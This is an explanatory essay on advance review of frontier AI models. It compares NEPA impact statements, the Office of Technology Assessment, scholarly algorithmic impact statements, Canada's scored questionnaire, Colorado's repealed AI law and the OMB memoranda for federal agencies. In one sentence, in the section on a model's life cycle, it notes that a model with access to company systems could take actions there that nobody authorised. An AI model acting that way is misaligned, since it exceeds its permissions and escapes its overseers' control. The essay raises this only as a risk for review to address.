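# Impact statements, assessment offices and other forms of advance review for frontier AI

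## Environmental impact statements, technology assessment and the proposals for AI

Prospective assessment is the official study of an action's likely effects before anyone decides whether to take it. The United States has tried it in two forms. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write down the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on the likely effects of new technologies from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995. Legislators and researchers now propose similar assessments for the most capable AI models, or an independent public body to examine each one. Much of their vocabulary (impact statement, alternatives, public comment) comes from environmental law, where the terms have fairly exact meanings and some require less than they seem to.

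### The NEPA sequence

The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970) required every federal agency to include "a detailed statement" of environmental effects with its proposals for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Agencies use much of the procedure to determine which actions meet that description.

A project needs NEPA review only if a federal agency has some discretion over it and some control over the outcome. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), the common cases are permits and infrastructure funding, while private projects with little or no federal money fall outside the law. Most frontier AI therefore falls outside it too. A company that trains a model on its own computers with its own money needs no federal permit for the training, so an AI counterpart to NEPA would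 need its own statute.

Once NEPA applies, the agency looks for a categorical exclusion: a class of action that, on its record, does not normally affect the environment significantly. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) contain one for reducing wildfire fuel by controlled burning, for example. Applying an exclusion takes days or weeks, by the account of Manitius, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, and the vast majority of NEPA reviews end there. An exclusion is not an exemption, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The agency is still applying the law, and it typically checks whether something unusual about the site makes the general rule unsafe. The flowchart in the Council on Environmental Quality's *The NEPA Process* (2026) shows another early exit, which is to rely on a review that an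 agency has already completed. (The Council is the White House body that advises on the law.)

If neither exception applies, the agency must judge whether significant effects are reasonably foreseeable. If it expects none, or does not know, it writes an environmental assessment of at most 75 pages to settle only that question. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact, which ends the process, or to a full environmental impact statement. If significant effects look likely from the start, the agency skips the assessment and prepares the statement.

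Work on the statement opens with a public notice of intent, which must invite comment on effects and alternatives. The statement itself then has to cover:

- the reasonably foreseeable effects, and the adverse ones that nobody could avoid if the project went ahead
- a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, including the consequences of doing nothing
- the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity
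- any irreversible commitment of federal resources

The applicant, such as a pipeline company, may write the impact statement or pay a contractor to do it. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026), the agency must then evaluate the statement independently and take responsibility for its contents. Congress capped the statement at 150 pages (300 for extraordinarily complex proposals) and in 2023 set a two-year deadline. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, puts the average time taken in the past at four and a half years.

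For decades, agencies then published a draft, collected comments, answered the substantive ones in a final version and issued a record of decision. The draft, which outsiders tend to see as central to the process, had a weak legal basis because the requirement came from government-wide regulations, which the Council on Environmental Quality rescinded in April 2025. Agencies' procedures since then generally make drafts optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* (2026), and the Department of Energy states in its version that no statute requires one. Even under the old practice, an agency did not have to change anything in response to a comment.

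The review of a proposed ski resort, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, shows how the steps fit together. In the early 1980s the U.S. Forest Service was considering a permit for the resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. It compared several sizes of resort with no resort. It predicted that within a decade 31 animal species on the mountain would decline and 24 would increase, and it warned of smoke and exhaust from the houses and cars that a resort would attract. After reading the draft statement, the state's Department of Game objected that the valley's deer herd, which had more than 30,000 animals in the area most affected, could shrink by over half. The final statement gave both this estimate and the Forest Service's own, a possible 15 percent. The Service then approved the second-largest version, with 16 lifts and room for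 8,200 skiers at a time, and told its local supervisor to work out measures to limit the damage.

Opponents sued, and an appeals court held that the Service needed a developed plan for limiting the damage before it could grant the permit. The Supreme Court reversed in 1989. It held that an agency must take a "hard look" at the consequences, but once it has properly identified and evaluated them, it may decide that other values matter more. The Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected to lose every deer in the herd. In a 2025 decision about a railway, the Court again described NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*. Courts can therefore require an agency to examine the consequences, within limits, but cannot use NEPA to require a particular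 decision.

The 1989 opinion also explains how a review that binds nobody can still be useful. It gives the agency information that it might otherwise have missed, and it informs other people, some of whom hold powers that the agency lacks. At Sandy Butte, the main threat to the deer and the air came from private building outside the national forest. County and state governments controlled that building, and the impact statement gave them notice in time to act. A published assessment of an AI model might work the same way for regulators, insurers or large customers, but only if it reached them early and contained information they could use.

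### The Office of Technology Assessment

OTA began its studies on request, whereas a NEPA review begins with a proposal for action. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, on his or her own behalf or for the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board could also request one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, plus the director as a nonvoting member. Staff wrote the studies with the help of outside experts and contractors, and an advisory council drawn mostly from outside government could review the findings at the board's request. The statute required OTA to identify a technology's probable effects, find other ways to reach the same goal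 and compare their consequences. OTA's reports accordingly laid out policy options and left the choice to Congress. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in just over two decades. The statute, which Congress never repealed, forbids the office to run laboratories or test facilities, a limit that matters more for AI than it did for most of OTA's subjects. An office revived under that statute could study frontier models but would have to get its test results from others.

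### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. Legislators need something they can measure, so several laws and bills count the computing operations used in training and set the threshold at 10^26. Unlike a ski resort, which changes little after it gets a permit, a model passes through several stages, and a review could take place at any of them.

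Before training, the developer chooses the data, the size of the model and the number of chips. A review at this point would come while any part of the plan could still be changed, but reviewers would have no model to test and would have to extrapolate from smaller or earlier ones.

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data, and the developer saves copies along the way that evaluators can test. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse some requests. This can change what the model can do and what it tends to do, so reassuring test results from an early copy may not hold for the finished model.

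Employees then use the model internally, often for programming and research, before any customer has access. A review at public release would miss this stage, when some risks are already present. Thieves can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), staff can misuse it, and a model with access to company systems can take actions there that nobody authorised.

A developer may release a model in steps, first to selected partners and later to the general public. As long as the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can restrict or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them, so publishing weights is the closest AI equivalent to the "irreversible" commitments that a NEPA statement must list. After release, developers retrain models and attach new tools to them, and customers build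 them into products that the developer did not anticipate. Because of such changes, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) argue in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that a document written at one moment suits AI badly, and that designers should keep updating it with evidence from use.

NEPA offers a partial solution to the problem of reviewing something that keeps changing. Agencies may write one broad statement for a whole programme and then a shorter one for each project under it, a practice known as tiering. For AI, that might mean a full assessment for each new generation of models and a brief supplement for each update. Someone would still have to decide when an update was large enough to need another full assessment.

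### Three families of proposals

Impact statement requirements make the developer, or an agency working from the developer's information, responsible for assessing a particular model before a particular step. California enacted a modest version in September 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model.

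A congressional office, either a revived OTA or a unit inside an existing body, would study whole technologies at the request of legislators. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken on some of OTA's old work. In April 2025 it published a technology assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects.

Some proposals would have independent public assessors examine the models themselves. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

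The families differ most in how much the reviewer knows. A developer that writes its own statement has the best information and an obvious interest in a mild conclusion. A congressional office has no such interest, but unless Congress gives it access, it sees little beyond what is already public. A testing body can have both independence and access, but it needs scarce technical staff and adequate legal powers. Under any of the three, the rules could let the developer proceed after a bad result or make it wait for consent.

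Two neighbouring subjects use almost the same words as proposals for AI impact statements. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in June with four co-sponsors, would have the Environmental Protection Agency study the energy, water, pollution and noise of AI, and would require annual reports from the operators of data centres above 50 megawatts. It covers the physical footprint of computing, not whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network. Saren writes about agencies that use AI to draft environmental impact statements, not about reviews of AI itself.

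### The case for reviewing in advance

The simplest argument for advance review is that a warning is harder to act on once a developer has spent heavily on a model, promised it to customers and told investors about it. In the 1989 case the Supreme Court valued early review because it keeps an agency from discovering an effect only "after resources have been committed or the die otherwise cast". A second argument is that the people who bear the risk are mostly not the developer's customers and cannot inspect the model, so without a duty to assess and publish, they depend on what the company chooses to tell them. A written forecast also gives others a record to check against what later happens.

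David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the standing difficulty with advance review in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say which change is needed. Later the effects are plain, but industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, took the most serious problem with cars to be the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

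Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma named after him, so people who cite it in favour of early assessment are only partly fair to him. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and continuing to look for signs of error after making them. On that view, a developer that releases a model gradually and can withdraw it may be doing more good than one that writes a long prediction.

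AI does not fit the dilemma perfectly, however, because evaluators can test a finished model before its release, while the developer still has sole control of it (unless someone steals it). Review at that point seems to me to avoid the worst of both the early ignorance and the late entrenchment, which is probably the best argument for it. But by then the developer has already spent the money on training and may have begun using the model internally, and testing what a model can do does not predict what millions of people will do with it.

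## What legal scholars learned from applying the environmental model to algorithms

Between 2015 and 2021, American scholars adapted NEPA to mass surveillance, then to police software that predicts crime, and eventually to automated decision systems generally. Their main texts all predate ChatGPT, so their implications for frontier models are partly inferred. But the scholars had to decide what to do about NEPA's known weaknesses. The most serious is that a review can be complete and change nothing, and that problem would carry over to AI.

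### From pollution to software

Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, compared surveillance to factory smoke in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015). A shop that tracks customers' phones or a city that hangs cameras over a street benefits from the data, while passers-by lose privacy, often without knowing that anyone is watching. Froomkin proposed that organisations publish a "Privacy Impact Notice" before starting any large project of this kind.

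He kept NEPA's exemptions for minor projects and the right to sue over an inadequate document. Ideally, private companies would also have to provide a notice, even if they needed no federal money or permit. He wanted organisations to go on reporting once a project was running, because agencies under NEPA seldom check their forecasts against results. He started with disclosure because he thought the United States knew too little to do more. Nobody had good figures for who was collecting what data, or for the harm it did. Supporters of AI impact statements can make much the same argument.

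Froomkin's best example of what publicity can do comes from Seattle, where the police spent a $2.6 million federal grant on a wireless network without consulting anyone. The network had 160 access points and could also track any phone within range. When a local newspaper revealed it in 2013, the police quickly promised to switch it off until the public had debated it. By then they had bought and installed the equipment. A notice before the purchase would have allowed the debate to happen first.

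Andrew Selbst, another legal scholar, stayed closer to the environmental model. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst, 2018) proposed that police departments write an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Departments were buying these systems without knowing whether they worked or whether they discriminated. The only two independent evaluations at the time, in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, had found no benefit over ordinary policing.

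Selbst kept five of the six requirements that NEPA's regulations then set for comparing alternatives, leaving out the duty to consider options outside the agency's jurisdiction, which rarely arises for a police force. Under his proposal, a police department would compare several systems and configurations and consider buying nothing. It would measure how well each system predicted crime and how unequally its errors and burdens fell on different racial groups. It would not have to explain why an algorithm produced a disparity, because in some cases nobody can. This approach also suits frontier models, because their developers can measure behaviour that they cannot explain.

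Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, extended the idea from the police to public agencies. Their process begins with a review before the agency acquires a system, followed by disclosure and a period for public comment. They added two steps that NEPA lacks: a period in which people can challenge the system on due process grounds, and periodic renewal of the whole assessment. According to the summary in IFOW's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the agency would assess itself, but outside researchers would also get a way to examine the system. Much of the scheme's leverage comes from the government's ability, as the customer, to decline to buy, which would put much less pressure on a frontier developer with millions of other customers.

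Two 2021 papers borrowed less of the procedure and paid more attention to the institutions around it. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) kept NEPA's aims of early thought and a written record, but examined how they would fare inside a private technology company. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by researchers at Data & Society, compared impact assessments across several policy fields. It treated the environmental statement as one type of assessment with its own history, rather than as the template for algorithms.

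### The problem of empty procedure

In the ski resort case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley*, the Supreme Court ruled that NEPA forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Froomkin wrote that an agency could therefore, in theory, describe a plan to poison a neighbourhood so thoroughly that its impact statement would survive the toughest review in court.

According to HistoryLink, an online encyclopaedia of Washington State history, the Court also held in the same decision that NEPA does not require a "worst case analysis" where scientific information is insufficient. This matters more for AI than it did for deer, because there is little direct evidence about the harms people fear most from frontier models, such as help with a biological weapon or a loss of human control. If Congress copied NEPA's wording into an AI statute without addressing worst cases, a developer could plausibly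 argue that it was allowed to leave them out.

Courts can fault an agency for what it omitted but not for what it decided, so agencies have good reason to omit nothing. In *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002), Karkkainen argued that NEPA is criticized as both weak and slow for the same reason, that predictions made in advance are always inexact and open to dispute. Agencies protect themselves against lawsuits by adding more material instead of improving the analysis, which produces long, expensive documents from which readers learn little. An AI developer's lawyers would have the same incentive, and language models have made documents of several hundred pages much cheaper to produce.

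Agencies can also avoid the full statement by promising measures that will bring a project's effects below the threshold of significance. They can then stop at the short assessment and issue a "mitigated finding of no significant impact". Froomkin puts the ratio at roughly one full statement for every hundred projects that reach the short assessment. Some critics see this practice as an institutional way around the law.

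Bradley Karkkainen, whose work both Froomkin and Selbst cite on the practice, also gave the main reply to that criticism. He argued that agencies are under pressure to design less harmful projects from the start to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a full statement. If so, some of NEPA's greatest benefits come from projects that never receive one. Selbst accepted this argument for policing because a department that chose fairer software to avoid the paperwork would have fulfilled the law's purpose. He expected companies to start selling certified tests that departments could use to show that their software had no serious discriminatory effect.

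The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011), from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points out that agencies do not always carry out the measures they promise. Even when they do, they may not monitor the results or publish them. So nobody can say with much confidence how often the escape route improves a project rather than just its description. Selbst gives an example from policing. Chicago planned to offer social services to the people on its list of those likely to be involved in shootings, which would have been a good mitigation measure, but instead used the list to pick people for closer surveillance.

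For frontier models, the equivalent would be a shorter review for a developer that adopted a safeguard, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or keeping the model on its own computers. That could be worthwhile if someone checked that the safeguard was in place and still worked some months after release. Without that check, the developer would get the shorter review just for promising a safeguard. Standard tests have a further weakness, because a developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in general.

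Selbst also addressed the objection that impact statements in other fields, such as the racial impact statements several states attach to changes in sentencing law, achieve little. Many of these statements run to a few pages and describe a decision already made, so the only choice left is whether to approve a proposal that already has momentum. He thought a statement would do better if it compared real alternatives before anyone had committed money. California's summaries for frontier models, which need not appear until the day of release, look more like the short statements.

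His main proposed fix was to give courts more power. A statute on police algorithms could expressly let judges review the choice itself and tell them to give extra weight to avoiding discrimination. He acknowledged that judges would then be deciding questions of fairness on which there is no agreed standard, and that American courts defer so heavily to the police that they might not use the power.

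### How far the comparison holds

The most obvious difference is that NEPA binds public agencies, whereas private companies build frontier models. Private applicants already write some environmental statements, so this difference alone matters less than it seems, but in those cases a federal agency still decides whether to grant a permit. If a law required only an impact statement for a frontier model, the developer would be writing it to inform its own decision, and the public would be able to read it.

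Selbst's 2021 article explains that regulators depend on companies' cooperation because only the people who build a system know enough to assess it. This gives companies a good deal of practical discretion over what an assessment contains, and liability and profit give them reasons to be less candid. For example, an admission that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen would be valuable to a regulator, but also to a plaintiff's lawyer. Selbst concluded that assessments would struggle at first to change what companies build. He was more hopeful about the written record, because lawmakers can learn from documents even when companies comply only in part. That learning would be useful for frontier AI, but it is slow and does little about a dangerous model that a company is releasing this month.

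A building project also has a site. The Forest Service knew which valley the resort would affect, and the state's wildlife officials knew about the valley's deer. Policing software is partly tied to a place too, since a department knows its city and residents can comment on how the software would work there. A general-purpose model has no location and no fixed use. The same model may write software, tutor children and help somebody commit fraud. A developer's list of every foreseeable effect would be either endless or vague. Assessors can get around part of the problem by examining dangerous capabilities instead of uses, because a model that can find ways into computer networks is a concern whoever the customer is. This works for severe misuse but much less well for effects on jobs or education, which depend on what millions of customers do.

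Alternatives are harder to define as well. Selbst conceded that even a police algorithm has a practically infinite number of them, so courts would have to work out which are "reasonable". For a frontier model, the baseline of doing nothing is also unstable. The mountain stays roughly as it was, at least for a while, after an agency refuses a permit, but a competitor may release a similar model a few months after a developer holds one back. Any developer could use that prospect to make its own release look harmless by comparison.

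In this literature, the environmental analogy is weakest on measurement. Froomkin observed that privacy has no standard unit, so two intrusions are hard to compare. Dennis Hirsch, who had earlier applied environmental law to privacy, disagreed in correspondence, arguing that one can count the records that escape in a data breach just as one can measure what leaves a smokestack. Froomkin replied that outsiders can sample air and water, but much of the collection of data, and all of its storage and combination, happens out of sight. His reply applies even more strongly to a model that only the developer's employees use.

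Selbst found a different difficulty. People define fairness in incompatible ways, and whoever writes the statement gets the first choice of definition. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues generalised the point in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argue that assessors construct an "impact" in order to evaluate a harm and act on it. The impact is distinct from the harm itself, and can misrepresent it if an organisation picks measures for its own convenience.

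Frontier models fit this account, except that there is less to argue about with the gravest risks than with fairness, because hardly anyone disputes that a mass-casualty attack would be bad. People disagree about how probable an attack is, and about whether a score on biology questions is much evidence of whether a real person could make a weapon. Environmental baselines are also less solid than the contrast implies. For instance, the two official forecasts for the deer at Sandy Butte were far apart. The fields differ in degree, but the difference is large because ecologists agreed on how to count deer.

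The last difference concerns expertise. In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) recalled the hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. They questioned why anyone should expect legislators to become experts on every subject, and argued that an assessment should bring together many kinds of expertise. Environmental review does this fairly well, since universities, state agencies and conservation groups all employ biologists who can visit the site. Outside specialists in AI exist too, but they cannot examine a model unless the developer gives them access. They are therefore limited by access as much as by knowledge, and a law can narrow that gap. Selbst's earlier article notes that auditors can learn a great deal by testing a system as a black box, comparing its inputs with its outputs without seeing how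 it works inside.

### What the authors thought an assessment needs

These scholars all expected impact assessments to depend on people as well as documents. In *Assembling Accountability*, the developer has to answer to a forum, a group of people outside the organisation who can question its account and pass judgement on it. Froomkin expected that hardly anyone whose data a project collected would read the notice, so he counted on journalists and groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation to read it for them, much as the Sierra Club has long used environmental statements. Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Governing with Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, warned that the choice of whom to invite, and when, shapes what an assessment can achieve. If outsiders first see a finished summary of a frontier model's assessment on release day, they can criticise it but have little chance to contest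 the release.

The forum also needs methods that it shares with the developer. If every company chooses its own tests and its own definition of a serious risk, outsiders can't compare two statements or say that one of them is wrong. Metcalf and colleagues wanted assessors to keep their measures as close as possible to the harms people actually suffer, and to involve affected communities in choosing those measures. Selbst's 2021 article suggests tying the paperwork to "pause points", moments in development when a company can stop and hand over information anyway. An obvious one would be the end of training, before employees start using the model.

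There also have to be consequences when an assessment is inadequate or its findings are bad. Froomkin relied on lawsuits over incomplete notices, which can delay a project. Selbst suggested a stronger measure for public agencies, which would set targets in advance and automatically cut off a system's funding if it missed them. A frontier developer that relies on private investment has no such public funding to lose, so a legislature would have to find another penalty, such as suspending the model's release. Selbst wrote that a statement showing a system to be highly discriminatory might embarrass a department into changing course, but that there was good reason to think politicians would still have to step in.

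## Impact assessments already required for algorithms

Canada's federal government has required its departments to assess automated decision systems since 2020, the year before Selbst's article appeared. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that put a similar duty on private companies, and the White House budget office imposed one on US federal agencies. These duties apply when a system is used in a way that affects people, such as deciding who gets a benefit or a loan. Building a powerful model does not trigger them, which limits the lessons for frontier AI. But they show what happens to the scholars' idea when officials have to turn it into a form with deadlines, and Colorado shows how easily a legislature can drop it.

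### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal department uses to make or support an administrative decision about a client. The directive places no direct duty on companies that sell software to the government, but the department must get enough documentation from them to complete its impact assessment.

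The assessment is an online questionnaire. The May 2026 version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover the reasons for automating, the algorithm, the data, the decision and the likely effects on people. Each answer earns points, which add up to a "raw impact score" of at most 169. The mitigation questions cover topics such as consultation, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision, and produce a separate score of at most 77.

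If a department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from the raw impact score. Otherwise, the raw score stands. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, places the system at one of four levels, which determines many of the department's duties under the directive.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert reviewers | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | none | the system may make it |
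| II (moderate) | 26–50% | at least one | the system may make it |
| III (high) | 51–75% | at least one | a human must make it |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | at least two | a human must make it, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

Suppose a department plans a tool to rank applications for a disability grant, and the department's answers give a raw impact score of 90. That is 53 percent of the maximum, which puts the tool at level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, or 79 percent of those available, it gets no deduction and the tool stays at level III. With 62 points, it passes 80 percent and can deduct 13.5 from the raw score. The remaining 76.5 is 45 percent of the maximum, so the tool drops to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision on each grant.

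The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and a system with the maximum raw score would still end up at 85 percent, well inside level IV. Taking the measures that a level requires does not lower the level. A department can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information.

The score looks more precise than it is. The points measure neither the probability of harm nor its size, so a score of 90 does not mean that a system is twice as dangerous as one that scores 45. The points also reflect somebody's judgement about what matters. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for effects on things such as people's rights, health and income. The instructions tell officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so on a risk question, ignorance makes a system look safer. That may do little harm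 when a department is assessing simple software that it understands, but it would be a bad rule for a frontier model, because much of the risk comes from things that nobody knows.

The department has to complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers still describe what it built. It publishes the second version on a government website in English and French. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Canada's timing, at least, matches what Selbst and others recommended, since the first assessment comes while the department can still change the design.

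From level II upwards, the department must also publish an expert review, or a plain-language summary of one, before using the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) recommends experts with about five years' relevant experience and a review period of about one to three months. The experts should have access to the model "where possible". They check the questionnaire answers against the supporting documents, and if the two do not match, they should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy.

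This is a real check, but the department controls much of it. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. It can reject a recommendation as long as it gives its reasons, which it doesn't have to publish. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance across government. For most systems, then, the regime works much like NEPA, in that the department may go ahead once it has published the required documents. The main exceptions are the approval requirement at level IV and the duties that follow automatically from the score, such as human decisions at level III.

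Many systems may never reach an outside reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine-learning tool for managing the employment insurance workload. The tool had a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, too low for any deduction, and was rated level I. At that level the department needed no peer review and did not have to notify the people whose files the tool helped to sort. The rating may well be right, because the tool prioritises work for officers who then do the recalculation. But the department's own answers produced the low score, which removed the requirement for an expert to check them. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes the same dependence on self-assessment in tools from Dubai and Ghana.

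There is a little experimental evidence on whether filling in such a form changes people's views. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, gave 38 university students one of three questionnaires: Canada's, Microsoft's or one from the US government's council of chief information officers. The students assessed an imaginary AI video agent in small teams, with each member playing a scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Afterwards, half of them named a different value as the most urgent to protect. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. They also suggested more practical remedies than before.

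The wording of each form visibly influenced the students' concerns. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and no one who used the other two did. Several who used the American form, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about children. So a form can draw attention to harms that people would have missed, but it may help much less in spotting harms that its designers left out. Several students could not work out how Canada's form turned their answers into a score. The study was small, lasted one 80-minute class, involved no real product and did not test for statistical significance. It measured what the students thought, so it cannot show that using a form would change how an official with a budget and a launch date acts.

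### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado tried to put the duty on private companies. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), it applied to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident could get things such as a job, a loan, housing, insurance, schooling or health care.

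The "deployer", the company that used the system, had to do most of the assessment work. It had to assess each high-risk system at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, benefits, data and performance metrics, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and the plans for monitoring. After a modification, the company also had to state how far its use of the system had departed from what the developer intended.

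A company that buys AI software often knows little about how it works, so the law required developers to describe the training data in general terms, explain how they had tested for discrimination, list known limitations and harmful uses, and provide whatever else the buyer needed for its assessment. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and its known customers.

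Deployers had to keep these assessments for at least three years after they last used the system, but did not have to publish them. Developers had to post only a summary of the kinds of high-risk system they sold and how they managed the risks. Froomkin's journalists and campaign groups would therefore have had little to read. But the law went further than NEPA by also requiring companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. If the attorney general brought a case, the court would start by presuming that a company had taken that care if it had met the law's requirements, including the assessment. This gave companies a strong reason to complete the assessment, but it is less clear whether they would have had much reason to make it candid.

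The law also dealt only with discrimination, so a system that treated every group equally badly could have passed its assessment. The law did not cover a model's ability to help someone attack a computer network.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but asked the legislature to reconsider it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. A working group that the governor convened in autumn 2025 produced the framework for a replacement.

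Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the law, and on 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The legal news site LawFuel reported that this was the first time the federal government had tried to have a state AI law struck down. The department mainly argued that provisions meant to promote diversity violated equal protection. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of both sides. The legislature passed the replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

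The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repealed and replaced the old provisions. It dropped the annual impact assessment, the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the 90-day report to the attorney general, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains. A company must now give notice before it uses automated technology to influence a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a trained human reconsider the decision, as far as commercially reasonable. Developers must still give their customers basic documentation and tell them about material updates.

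The new duties apply from 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the state adopted its detailed rules in the second half of November 2026. xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the new law, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. At the start of December, therefore, Colorado had no AI impact assessment requirement in force under either law, and nobody knew when enforcement of the new law would begin.

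The repeal is weak evidence about whether assessments work, since no company ever had to complete one under the law. It is better evidence of how hard the requirement was to defend against the companies that would have had to comply, and later against the federal government. The old law was meant to find a discriminatory system before it had rejected many people, whereas the new one gives each rejected person a way to object. Objecting can work for a refused loan, because the applicant knows about the refusal and a human can reverse it, but it doesn't work for a harm that is hard to notice or impossible to undo.

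Few other states followed Colorado's original model. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025. Texas removed the assessment duty from its bill before enacting it that summer. California's privacy rules do require some businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act*, no other state had imposed governance duties as extensive as those in Colorado's 2024 law. Most well-known state laws take other approaches, which the National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* groups into safety rules for frontier developers and rules for particular products such as chatbots and deepfakes.

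### Rules for US federal agencies

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies to assess AI that affected people's safety or rights. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system under realistic conditions and have an office that had not helped build it review the evidence. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, a restriction that NEPA does not impose.

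Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, though OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year for a particular use. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement, after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency then had to report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

The Trump administration replaced this memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum mainly aims to speed up AI adoption, but it keeps much of the earlier structure. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI and write an impact assessment before they deploy it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights, safety or access to services. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs, along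 with the results of an independent review, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. Waivers remain available on similar grounds.

The agencies' duty to assess stayed in place after a change of party, even though the two administrations disagreed fiercely about AI. OMB was instructing agencies that answer to the president, whereas Colorado was regulating companies that could sue or lobby the governor.

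Compliance is harder to judge because agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses but not the assessments, so outsiders mostly see a list of systems with brief descriptions. The inventories have also been unreliable. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had listed a total of about 1,200 current or planned uses, and that only five had given complete information about every use. A few months later, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory was not AI.

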